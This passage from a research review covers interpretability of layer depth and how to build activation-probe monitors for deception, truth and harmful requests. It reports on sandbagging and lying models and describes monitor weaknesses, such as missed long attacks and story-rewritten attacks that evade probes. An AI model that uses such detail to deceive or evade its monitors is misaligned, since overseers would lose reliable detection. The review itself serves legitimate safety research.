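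The researchers acknowledge several limits. The experiments cover two families of models, the comparison between depths uses a single pair, and the results do not explain how a model solves problems with many steps if it does not compute them one after another. The sample of ten GSM8K problems is also small, although the same pattern appeared in several models. The effects were weaker in Qwen 3. Qwen 3 32B differed from all the other models in that it used all its layers, and its early layers seemed to collect information without building on one another until about layer 40. Additional layers still have some use, since among 132 base models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks even after the researchers controlled for width.

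Surplus layers also occur in image classifiers. Masarczyk and others (2023) found that sufficiently deep classifiers divide into two parts. The first layers make the classes linearly separable, while the later ones, called the tunnel, compress the activations and hardly affect accuracy. The tunnel's length depends on the network's capacity relative to the difficulty of the task. A probe for new kinds of images does worse on the tunnel's output than on the layers before it. The tunnel discards distinctions that are not needed to predict the training labels, much as the late layers of a language model can lose distinctions that are not needed to predict the next token. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the late layers in Csordás and colleagues' experiments contributed substantially to the prediction.

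### Following individual features

The length of a layer's contribution does not reveal which features it contains. A sparse autoencoder separates them by converting an activation x into feature strengths f and rebuilding the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)
x̂ = Df + c

The columns of D are the feature directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation accurately while using few features at once. Researchers then work out what a feature represents, mainly by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

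An autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder uses similar equations but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It can therefore replace the MLP, and its weights show which incoming directions activate each feature.

Separate autoencoders for layers 10, 11 and 12 may each learn their own version of a Texas feature. A crosscoder instead reads several layers together. It gives each feature a single strength but a separate direction for each layer:

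x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

If a feature's direction is long at one layer and almost zero at another, the feature is present in the first and absent from the second. When Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024, they found that most features were strongest at one layer. Some disappeared abruptly on either side of that layer, but the decline was often gradual, and many features remained substantially present at all layers. The lengths alone do not show whether a feature persists because the residual stream carries it forward or because later layers keep renewing it.

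Lindsey and others at Anthropic (2025) used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate. An attribution graph shows these effects for a single prompt as arrows.

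The graph for the Dallas prompt shows the two-step route through Texas, but also a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirms that it used the intermediate step. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples do not show how often a model reasons this way.

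The same researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features specific to one language were concentrated near the input and output, while many features for smallness and opposites in the middle layers were shared across languages. This fits the explanation for why abstraction falls near the output, because the next token has to be in a particular language even if the idea behind it isn't tied to one. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with a Chinese version of the question. The middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "long".

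### A band of layers in Claude

The Jacobian lens also gives a more precise range for the layers that contain abstract content. Gurnee and colleagues studied 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they numbered by relative depth from 0 to 100. They found that the lens shows persistent, abstract concepts from about 38 to about 92. They call this band a workspace, by analogy with a theory of consciousness in which many processes in the brain read from a shared store. The layers after the band are "motor" layers, tied to the next token.

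Several measurements change at these boundaries. Below 38, the lens output is mostly noise. Within the band, the same concept often stays at the top from one token to the next. Above 92, this persistence fades and the top word usually matches the model's next token. All of these measurements rely on the lens, which might fail to detect concepts in the first third of the network, so the researchers also ran a test without it. They blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …" and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at a certain proportion. This shows that something in the model itself changes at about that depth.

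The concepts in the band affect the model's answers. Replacing the model's internal concept of "spider" with "ant" as it processed the prompt about webs changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts that each needed one unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the concept swap was not simply inserting the new answer.

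Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. When they used the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were nearly unaffected. A property can therefore be readable and useful without appearing in the workspace. The lens directions explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and the method misses concepts that have no one-token name because each direction corresponds to a single token. Concepts in the band are in a form the model can put into words, but a linear probe may find a property in an earlier layer.

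The most informative example about depth is the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires the intermediate results 21 and 42 before the answer, 49. In Opus 4.5, all three numbers rose in the lens's ranking through the early workspace layers. The number 21 reached the top at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the calculation depended on these numbers at the depths where the lens had found them.

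### Do the findings conflict?

The Dallas graph is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' results. Their skipping experiments show that layers in the first half build on one another, and two dependent steps need only a small part of a network. A multi-step calculation can also involve just a few features. If a dependent step changes a tenth of the squared length of what a later layer adds, the measured change is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, and a single concept probably makes up much less than a tenth. The measure could therefore stay low even when the layers pass on something important.

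The choice of problems may also matter. Solutions in GSM8K write out their intermediate results, which the model can then read as input instead of computing them again. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing workspace content harmed performance on GSM8K much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Problems that a model has to solve without writing out intermediate results are therefore a better test of how it uses depth.

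The arithmetic results appear to conflict. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that later steps of a calculation use later layers, whereas in Opus 4.5 successive results became dominant in order, well into the second half of the layers. The Opus 4.5 result comes from one prompt in a different model, so both findings may be correct. The broader claim that language models do not build on intermediate results in their second half seems too strong, but there is good support for the claim that most late computation refines the prediction of the next token.

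Other researchers have tested whether models use more layers for harder problems, with mixed results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) supports Csordás and colleagues. It found that larger models made effective use of about the same share of their layers as smaller ones, and that models did not use significantly more of their depth for harder problems. The study also compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained on long written reasoning from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and concludes that this training does not lead models to use their full depth either.

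The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes opposing evidence that some tasks requiring several facts in succession need a minimum number of layers, and that models with fewer layers often fail at them. In one study it covers, letting lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other tokens substantially improved accuracy on such tasks. This suggests that models sometimes work out a needed fact at too high a layer for the next step to use it.

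A model can answer a multi-step question correctly without the steps appearing in order across its layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used Patchscopes, a method that transplants an activation into another prompt so that the model puts its content into words. When a Llama 3 model was given three-step questions, the answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.6 on average, the second intermediate fact at layer 15.3 and the first at layer 17.8. At the last token of the question's subject, the order was closer to the expected one in some cases, but the answer still often came first. When the answer appears before the intermediate steps, it may come from a direct association, like the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

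Training may explain part of the disagreement. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on questions about family relationships, which get harder with more links. Models with unrestricted extra training on the task used more layers to combine information for harder questions and reached plausible answers earlier for easier ones. When the training also had to preserve general language ability, models began combining information at earlier layers but did not reach plausible answers earlier for easier questions. Csordás and colleagues saw a similar contrast in arithmetic. Small models they trained from scratch used more layers for calculations with more steps, but extra training of Llama 3.2 3B made little difference.

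## At which layers deception, falsehood and harmful requests are detected

The best layer for detecting deception varies widely between published layer sweeps, from about a quarter of the way up the network to almost the end. The choice of training examples seems to matter more than the choice of layer. Deception is about as abstract as any property that researchers have tried to read from a language model, because a lie can concern any topic and take any wording. Abstract content is often easiest to read near the middle of the network or somewhat later, but the sweeps give little support for choosing a fairly deep layer for a deception monitor on that basis.

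### Scoring a detector

Most of these studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the fraction of pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive example scores higher, with ties counted as half. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive replies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies the scores 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so researchers can compare probes that use different scales without choosing thresholds.

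A monitor needs a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at that threshold. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. The probes' average AUROC on six new datasets was above 0.91. But at a threshold that flagged only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught just 43% of the high-stakes ones.

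### Deception on instruction

Most deception probes are trained on a model that has been instructed to deceive. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) used pairs of dialogues that differ only in the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave. One prompt describes the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. The user asks for a fact, and the reply is a true statement with its last five words removed, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so it could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only the reply, which is identical in both dialogues, so any difference in the activations must come from the system prompt through attention. The researchers hoped this difference would represent the model's intention to finish the sentence with a falsehood.

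"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" reads layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a relative depth of 27.5%. It tests the probes on deception less artificial than their training data, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. On a set of role-play dialogues, the probe's AUROC was 0.964.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, applied the same design to Llama-3.1-8B, using 306 facts. At each of the model's 32 layers, they averaged the activations over the reply's tokens and used the mean difference between honest and deceptive examples as the probe. In cross-validation, where each probe is scored on facts outside its training set, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 had an AUROC of 1.000.

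At an AUROC of 0.996, an honest reply outscores a deceptive one in about one pair in 250. Another sample of facts could easily reverse such small differences between layers, so the sweep gives no good reason to prefer layer 12 to layer 18. Bajwa and Poesio used layer 12 because their rule picks the earliest layer that ties for the top score. Picking the last layer on the plateau would have moved the relative depth from 37.5% to 62.5%.

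A plateau so close to 1 may also mean that the test is too easy. Each deceptive example differs from its honest counterpart in the same way, so a layer needs only a consistent trace of the word "deceptive" in the system prompt to score perfectly.

Harder tests support this suspicion. One uses 27 scenarios in which the assistant's answer is again identical in both versions. For example, a sales assistant assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester, and only the system prompt shows whether that is true. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe scored 0.992 on these scenarios. The best probe scored only 0.706 on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play dialogues, in which the scenario stays the same and the answers differ. In one, a student who has missed a deadline either admits to procrastinating or falsely claims that his grandmother had an operation. Bajwa and Poesio suggest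 that the earlier work reached 0.964 because it used a larger model, but they tested only one model themselves.

Researchers using the same kind of training data have also chosen much deeper layers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested ten wordings of the instructions at every layer and chose layer 47 of 64 in Qwen3 32B (about 73% depth) and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3 VL 8B (about 56%).

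Tiwari and colleagues describe a related experiment by Long and others (2025), in which models judged factual statements while instructed to answer truthfully, deceptively or neutrally. Probes were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B (44% of the depth) and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B (50%). But these probes predicted whether the model would answer "true" or "false", not whether it was being deceptive.

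*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varied the layer, the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts and the tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC on other datasets each choice explained. The instructions explained 70.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 71.0% in Llama-3.3-70B, while the layer explained 2.7% and 5.8%. These shares depend on the options tested, and including more poor layers would increase the layer's share. Still, a developer would probably gain more from tuning the instructions than from tuning the layer.

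### Four sizes of Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) contains the most detailed test of how stable the best layer is. Four Gemma 3 models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under an honest system prompt and once under instructions to answer falsely. At every layer, Kumar trained a probe on the activation at the answer's last token. For comparison, Kumar also tested whether a text-only classifier could identify the deceptive answers from their word statistics.

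| Model | Chosen layer | Relative depth | 95% interval for the peak layer | AUROC | Gain over text-only classifier | Mean AUROC in eight other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8 of 26 | 31% | 7 to 25 | 0.999 | 0.442 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 33 of 34 | 97% | 1 to 32 | 0.998 | 0.446 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 23 of 48 | 48% | 18 to 47 | 0.999 | 0.513 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 27 of 62 | 44% | 9 to 61 | 1.000 | 0.522 | 0.485 |

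The chosen layers follow no pattern, and the intervals, which Kumar obtained by resampling the data, cover most of each network. An earlier study by Boxo and others (2025) found that deception was easiest to detect about two thirds of the way through the network. All four intervals include that depth, but they are so wide that this hardly confirms the finding.

The choice of layer also depended on Kumar's decision to exclude the first 30% of layers. In every model, the AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15 to 20% of layers, but Kumar worried that probes there merely recognise the system prompt. The layer chosen for the 1B model is the first one after the excluded range. For the 4B model, the restricted search chose layer 33, whereas resampling without the restriction typically put the peak at layer 6. Excluding early layers does not solve the problem, because the residual stream can carry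 information about the system prompt through to the last layer.

One result suggests that this is what happened. The model failed to lie in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers, which still contained the correct answer. If the probe detected successful deception, it should have been worse at telling these failures from honest answers. In the 27B model it scored 0.998 on them, compared with 1.000 on answers that avoided the truth, and the two scores were just as close in the 4B model. The probe evidently detects that the model is working under deceptive instructions, whether or not it succeeds in lying. Kumar points out that a developer might still want to know this, since a model that tries to lie and fails is also a concern.

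The gain over the text-only classifier shows that the probe uses more than the answer's vocabulary. Part of the gain's apparent growth with model size is an artefact. A perfect probe can beat a classifier at chance by only 0.5, so the gains of 0.513 and 0.522 on the two largest models were possible only because the text-only classifier did worse than chance on them.

To test robustness, Kumar added one of eight styles to both system prompts, such as answering like a pirate or a small child. The probes had been trained only on ordinary answers, and their scores fell in every model, reaching chance in the 27B model. Kumar then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on ordinary answers and four of the styles. On the other four styles, these probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on average. Kumar concludes that the original probes were fragile because their training data was narrow.

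The second experiment is hard to interpret because the ordinary probes, those without extra styles, also did much better in it. On the four test styles, the 27B model's ordinary probe scored 0.485 in the first experiment and 0.921 in the second. Kumar attributes the difference to a change from layer 27 to layer 34. But the 4B model's ordinary probe also improved, from 0.778 to 0.916, and Kumar reports no change of layer there, so something else about the set-up may have changed. Within the second experiment, the extra styles improved scores by only about 0.06. Since Kumar tested one layer per model in each experiment, the results do not show whether probes work better on early, middle or late layers when the style changes.

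Changing the layer did not help the probes recognise other kinds of deception. Kumar also collected role-play lies and answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. In the 27B model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on the contradicted beliefs, so it mostly ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. When Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception, the average AUROC on new kinds fell slightly, by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model. The averages before retraining do not match the paper's table of individual scores, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. The results suggest that different kinds of deception lie along different directions in the model's activations.

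### From plausible statements to true ones

A truth probe should respond to whether a statement is correct, so it cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, since both are false. A deception probe should respond to what the model is trying to do. The advantage of truth is that researchers can check it without knowing the model's aims.

Much of the current work on truth probes goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which used simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find where a model might represent truth. They asked a LLaMA-2 model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and replaced some of its activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Three groups of activations influenced the answer. Those at the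 city's name probably represented the city, and those at the prompt's final token already contained the model's answer. The third group was at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark suspected that it represented whether the statement was true.

In the 40-layer LLaMA-2-13B, they read layer 15, the last layer of this group, at the full stop. They chose it for its influence on the answer, while most deception studies choose a layer by probe score. Their main observations also held at other layers, from the early-middle to the late-middle.

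The earliest layers do not separate true statements from false ones. The separation then appears quickly for simple statements and a few layers later for compound ones, such as "It is the case both that … and that …".

In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and their negations separate along the opposite direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that these layers represent something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are as closely associated in the false statement "Beijing is not in China" as in the true statement "Beijing is in China", so a probe trained on plain statements at these layers would classify both as true. By layer 12 the two directions are roughly at right angles, and in later layers they line up, as they should if the model represents truth itself.

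This is some of the best evidence that a more abstract version of a feature appears at later layers. A layer sweep on only plain statements would not show this, because those statements get the same labels whether they are labeled by association or by truth.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes simply detect probable text. Truth and probability are strongly correlated for plain statements about cities (0.85) but negatively correlated for negated ones (−0.63), since a model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets with a negative correlation. The truth probes did better, and their directions also affected the model's answers. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false city statements, negations included, to the activations for false statements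 about Spanish words moved LLaMA-2-13B's answers 85% of the way to those it gave for true ones. Because the statements are all uncontroversial, the method cannot distinguish truth from similar properties, such as being widely believed.

In Qwen2.5, and for statements that require counting, the best layer for detecting truth was much deeper than Marks and Tegmark's 37.5% depth, so that figure is not a general rule.

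*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learns to separate true from false statements linearly. In its training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false statements alongside false ones, so the accuracy of the text so far helps predict what comes next. The model first memorises individual facts, and only much later in training does it separate true from false. This toy model shows that a property as general as truth need not require many layers, but it does not show where a large model represents truth.

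### High-stakes and harmful requests

McKenzie and colleagues aim to detect high-stakes interactions, a broader category than harmful requests. It covers requests for medical or investment advice as well as questions about how to launder money. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, on many topics and in four languages. In one pair, the high-stakes example describes a town facing illegal dumping by a chemical plant, and the low-stakes example describes a teacher whose students are losing interest in a composting project.

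In a sweep across the layers of Llama-3.3-70B, probe accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly. The study used layer 31, which an earlier sweep had favoured. When the layer was chosen separately for each model, a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily had an average AUROC of 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B.

Vocabulary explains part of this performance. A classifier that only counts words was right on 88.9% of the training data, using words such as "crisis" and "minor". Because the researchers also used these data to choose the layer, their sweep may favour layers where such words are easy to read. On the six new datasets, the probe did far better than a classifier based on word statistics, so it must use more than vocabulary. But individual words could still mislead it. It flagged a user who had collected a food delivery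 through the emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

Bajwa and Poesio trained on a sample of the same examples but chose layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a relative depth of 62.5%, compared with 39% in the larger model. They suggest that a larger model may encode the stakes at a shallower relative depth. But they also chose the layer by AUROC instead of accuracy, used a different kind of probe and left out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of each message. On one dataset of real conversations, their best probe reached 0.774, while McKenzie and colleagues' probe for the larger model scored about 0.96.

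### Whether requests become readable before intentions

A property of the request might become readable at an earlier layer than the model's intention, because the request is part of the input, while the model has to form the intention in response to it. The table compares the layers researchers chose for each property. Scores are AUROCs unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Model | Property and training data | Tokens read | Layer | Relative depth | Best result on other data |
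|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Deception, unfinished facts | Reply | 22 of 80 | 27.5% | 0.964 on role-play |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Deception, unfinished facts | Reply | 12 of 32 | 37.5% | 0.706 on role-play |
| Kumar | Gemma 3, four sizes | Deception, answers to factual questions | Last token of reply | 8 of 26 to 33 of 34 | 31% to 97% | 0.485 to 0.759 in other styles |
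| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | Truth, simple statements | Final full stop | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | over 95% accuracy on a new topic |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy, replies to a stated belief | Reply | 19 of 32 | 59% | 0.879 on arithmetic |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | High stakes, synthetic messages | Whole conversation | 31 of 80 | 39% | 0.916 on average |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | High stakes, synthetic messages | Whole conversation | 20 of 32 | 62.5% | 0.774 on real conversations |

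In both Llama models that researchers have probed for deception and high stakes, the layer chosen for deception is earlier than the one chosen for high stakes. This is not a fair test of the order one might expect, with deception later, because the system prompt in the deception data states the intention outright. A deception probe may need only what one attention head can copy from that prompt, whereas judging the stakes requires combining information from a whole message. The median high-stakes example has 58 tokens for the probe to read, compared with six for deception.

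Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the best layer moves deeper as the behaviour becomes more complex. Sycophancy, for which the best layer is 19, means agreeing with a user who is wrong, so the model has to combine what the reply says with whether the user's claim is true. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the amount of computation matters more than abstraction. But their conclusion rests on three behaviours in one model, and the plateau for deception extends to layer 20, so the data are also consistent with nearly the same layer being best for all three.

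The layer where a probe scores best also may not be the first layer that contains the property. When Bajwa and Poesio added their high-stakes direction to the activations, it most influenced the model's own judgement of the stakes at layers 6 to 10, at least ten layers before the one where the probe scored best. Some properties of the person making a request may also be detectable in very early layers, as Okamoto and Sarti found for expertise, even if the stakes are easiest to read in later ones.

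A probe for harmful requests can detect its target at an earlier token than a probe for deception, even if both read the same layer. A monitor can read the request before the model writes anything, whereas a lie may form only during the reply.

### Controls that isolate deception

Choosing a deep layer because deception is abstract assumes that the probe detects deception. If it detects the topic, style or instructions instead, a sweep across layers finds the best layer for that property, which may be at another depth.

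Topic is the easiest of these to rule out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same facts in honest and deceptive examples, so recognising a topic such as Pluto doesn't help a probe tell them apart. Where the two classes use different text, as in the high-stakes data, a classifier based on word statistics shows how well vocabulary alone separates them.

Two tests are needed to check whether a probe is relying on style or instructions. The first keeps the reply the same and changes only the context, as with the cotton T-shirt, so the probe cannot use the wording but can still use the system prompt. The second keeps the context the same and changes the reply, as with the student's excuse, which rules out the system prompt but may let the probe use the wording. If a probe passes both tests, its success is much harder to attribute to style or instructions. Bajwa and Poesio's probes did well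 on the first and poorly on the second. Kumar's comparison of successful and failed lies is another good test for instructions, because both kinds of answer come from the same deceptive prompt.

A sycophancy detector can score well by recognising only agreement. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who is right. A detector that recognises only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the other 71% and tie with these 29%. Its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855 without any information about whether the user is right. The 0.940 at layer 19 is better, but by only 0.085. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test sycophantic against genuine agreement directly.

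Researchers usually run such controls only after they have chosen a layer on easier data. Finding the best layer for detecting deception would require running them at every layer, for example by training probes to separate successful from failed lies under the same instructions. If those probes were most accurate well above the layers where the instructions are readable, that would be evidence that detecting deception requires a deep layer.

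## How to choose or combine layers for a monitor

The best layer for a monitoring probe can depend on which tokens the probe reads, how it combines them, and which examples the developer uses to compare layers. A layer sweep should therefore use the same set-up as the finished monitor.

### The selection procedure

Suppose a developer wants to detect lies in a model with 32 layers. The developer must first define the target precisely enough that different people would label an example the same way. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids disputes about a model's intentions by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. In the paper's training data, earlier text, such as a tool's output, usually establishes the truth, so the labels do not depend on guesses about the model's beliefs.

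The developer then needs three sets of examples: a training set for the probes, a selection set for choosing the layer, and a test set for measuring the result. The selection set should differ from the training set in topic and style. Otherwise the sweep favours layers where a shortcut, such as the trace of a deceptive system prompt, is easy to read. Examples from the same source text belong in the same set, because a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the text.

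Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) divided their data this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini models. Their harmless training examples came from one Google product. The harmless examples for selection and testing came from another, with only non-coding requests used for selection and only coding requests for testing. Very long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) appeared only in the test set.

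The developer trains the same kind of probe at every layer and scores each one on the selection set, and also runs the controls for style and instructions at this step. If several neighbouring layers do about equally well, a layer in the middle of that range is a safer choice than an isolated peak. Neighbouring residual streams differ by only one layer's contribution, so a real advantage is unlikely to appear at one layer and vanish at the next. Finally, the developer sets the monitor's threshold on the selection set, scores the chosen probe once on the test set, and reports that score.

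The measure for comparing layers should reflect how the monitor will operate. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, a probe and a text monitor had almost the same AUROC, 0.980 and 0.976, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the probe caught 73% of the harmful steps and the text monitor only 35%. Comparing layers at one strict threshold can be unreliable, though, because with 100 harmless examples, a 1% threshold depends on a single example. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, therefore average the share of harmful examples caught over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced logarithmically so that the low rates count as much as the high ones.

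The threshold also has to suit whether the monitor acts on single steps or whole runs, because one that looks strict for single steps can be too loose for whole runs. In the same test, one agent's honest runs averaged about 78 steps. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of falsely flagging each step, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁷⁸, or 54%, of honest 78-step runs at least once. The real share is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster.

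### How much of a gap is noise

Differences between layers are often smaller than the uncertainty in each score. For an AUROC of A from n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, a standard approximation of the standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.90 with 100 examples of each kind, Q₁ is about 0.818, Q₂ about 0.853 and the standard error about 0.023. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 0.86 to 0.94. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many examples.

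Two layers are easier to compare if the developer scores both on the same examples. Some examples are hard at every layer, and a sample with many of them lowers both scores, so the difference between the scores varies less than the scores themselves. If both have the same standard error and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

SE × √(2(1 − r))

With r = 0.9, the standard error of the difference between two layers is about 0.010, compared with 0.032 if each layer had its own sample. A gap of 0.02 is then about two standard errors instead of about 0.6.

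The developer can estimate this uncertainty by resampling. This means drawing examples at random with replacement, calculating both layers' AUROCs on the same draw, and repeating the process a thousand times to see how much the difference between them varies. Examples from the same conversation are not independent, so the developer should draw whole conversations instead of individual examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise resample an agent's whole runs instead of single steps.

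Picking the best of 32 layers inflates the score. Suppose that every layer has a true AUROC of 0.90 and that their errors are independent. The highest of 32 normally distributed errors is on average 2.07 standard errors above zero, so the best layer would seem to have an AUROC of about 0.95. In a real sweep the errors are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, the expected inflation is

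2.07 × 0.023 × √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.015

This is still larger than many gaps between layers in published sweeps. Scoring the chosen layer on the test set removes the bias, because those examples did not influence the choice.

Kramár and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose between random seeds. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on the selection set. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, and for one type of probe the chosen seed did slightly worse. Changing the type of probe made more than ten times as much difference.

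### Where to read and how to pool tokens

The residual stream at the end of a layer is a sensible default because it includes every component's contribution so far. Both the Gemini probes and the FIBS probes read it. A developer can also include the attention and MLP outputs in the sweep, but a 32-layer model then has 96 candidates instead of 32. If the errors in their scores were independent, the best of the 96 scores would be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so a larger sweep needs more examples.

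A monitor usually also has to turn the activations at many tokens into a single score. The simplest method is to average the probe's score over all tokens, but this fails when the harmful part is a small fraction of the input. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt each score 10 and the others each score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest token score instead finds the harmful part but causes more false alarms on long inputs. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt triggers the monitor 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

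Methods between these extremes average over short stretches and take the highest result. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a moving average that weights the current token and the average so far equally. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected learns a weight for each token, takes a weighted average in every window of 10 tokens, and uses the highest average. They compared this probe with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier. The long prompts in their comparison were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

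| Detector | Ordinary short prompts falsely flagged | Harmless long prompts falsely flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
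| Selected probe, highest window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The attention probe learns its token weights, but it still missed 88% of long attacks. Training it on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones. It was much weaker on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, missing 42% of them, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

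All these probes read one layer, halfway through the model. Kramár and colleagues report no comparison between layers, so their results do not show that the middle is the best place to read. The two linear probes differ only in pooling, and changing the pooling cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to 2% but caused many more false alarms on long prompts. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that draw on this work.

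A monitor can also append a question to the input so that the model gathers the relevant information at one token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues append text that asks whether the input contains harmful biological information. Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" along with a ready-made answer. They run the probe once with "Yes" and once with "No" and use the difference between the scores, which cancels anything in the context that raises both scores equally. The wording of the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on their smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters. Answering a question takes additional computation, which may change which layer is best, so the layer sweep should include the appended question.

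### Reading several layers at once

A monitor can also read several layers instead of relying on one. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, both using the same six layers, at about 30, 42, 55, 67, 80 and 90% of the model's depth. They trained the probes on FIBS, their collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain knowing falsehoods.

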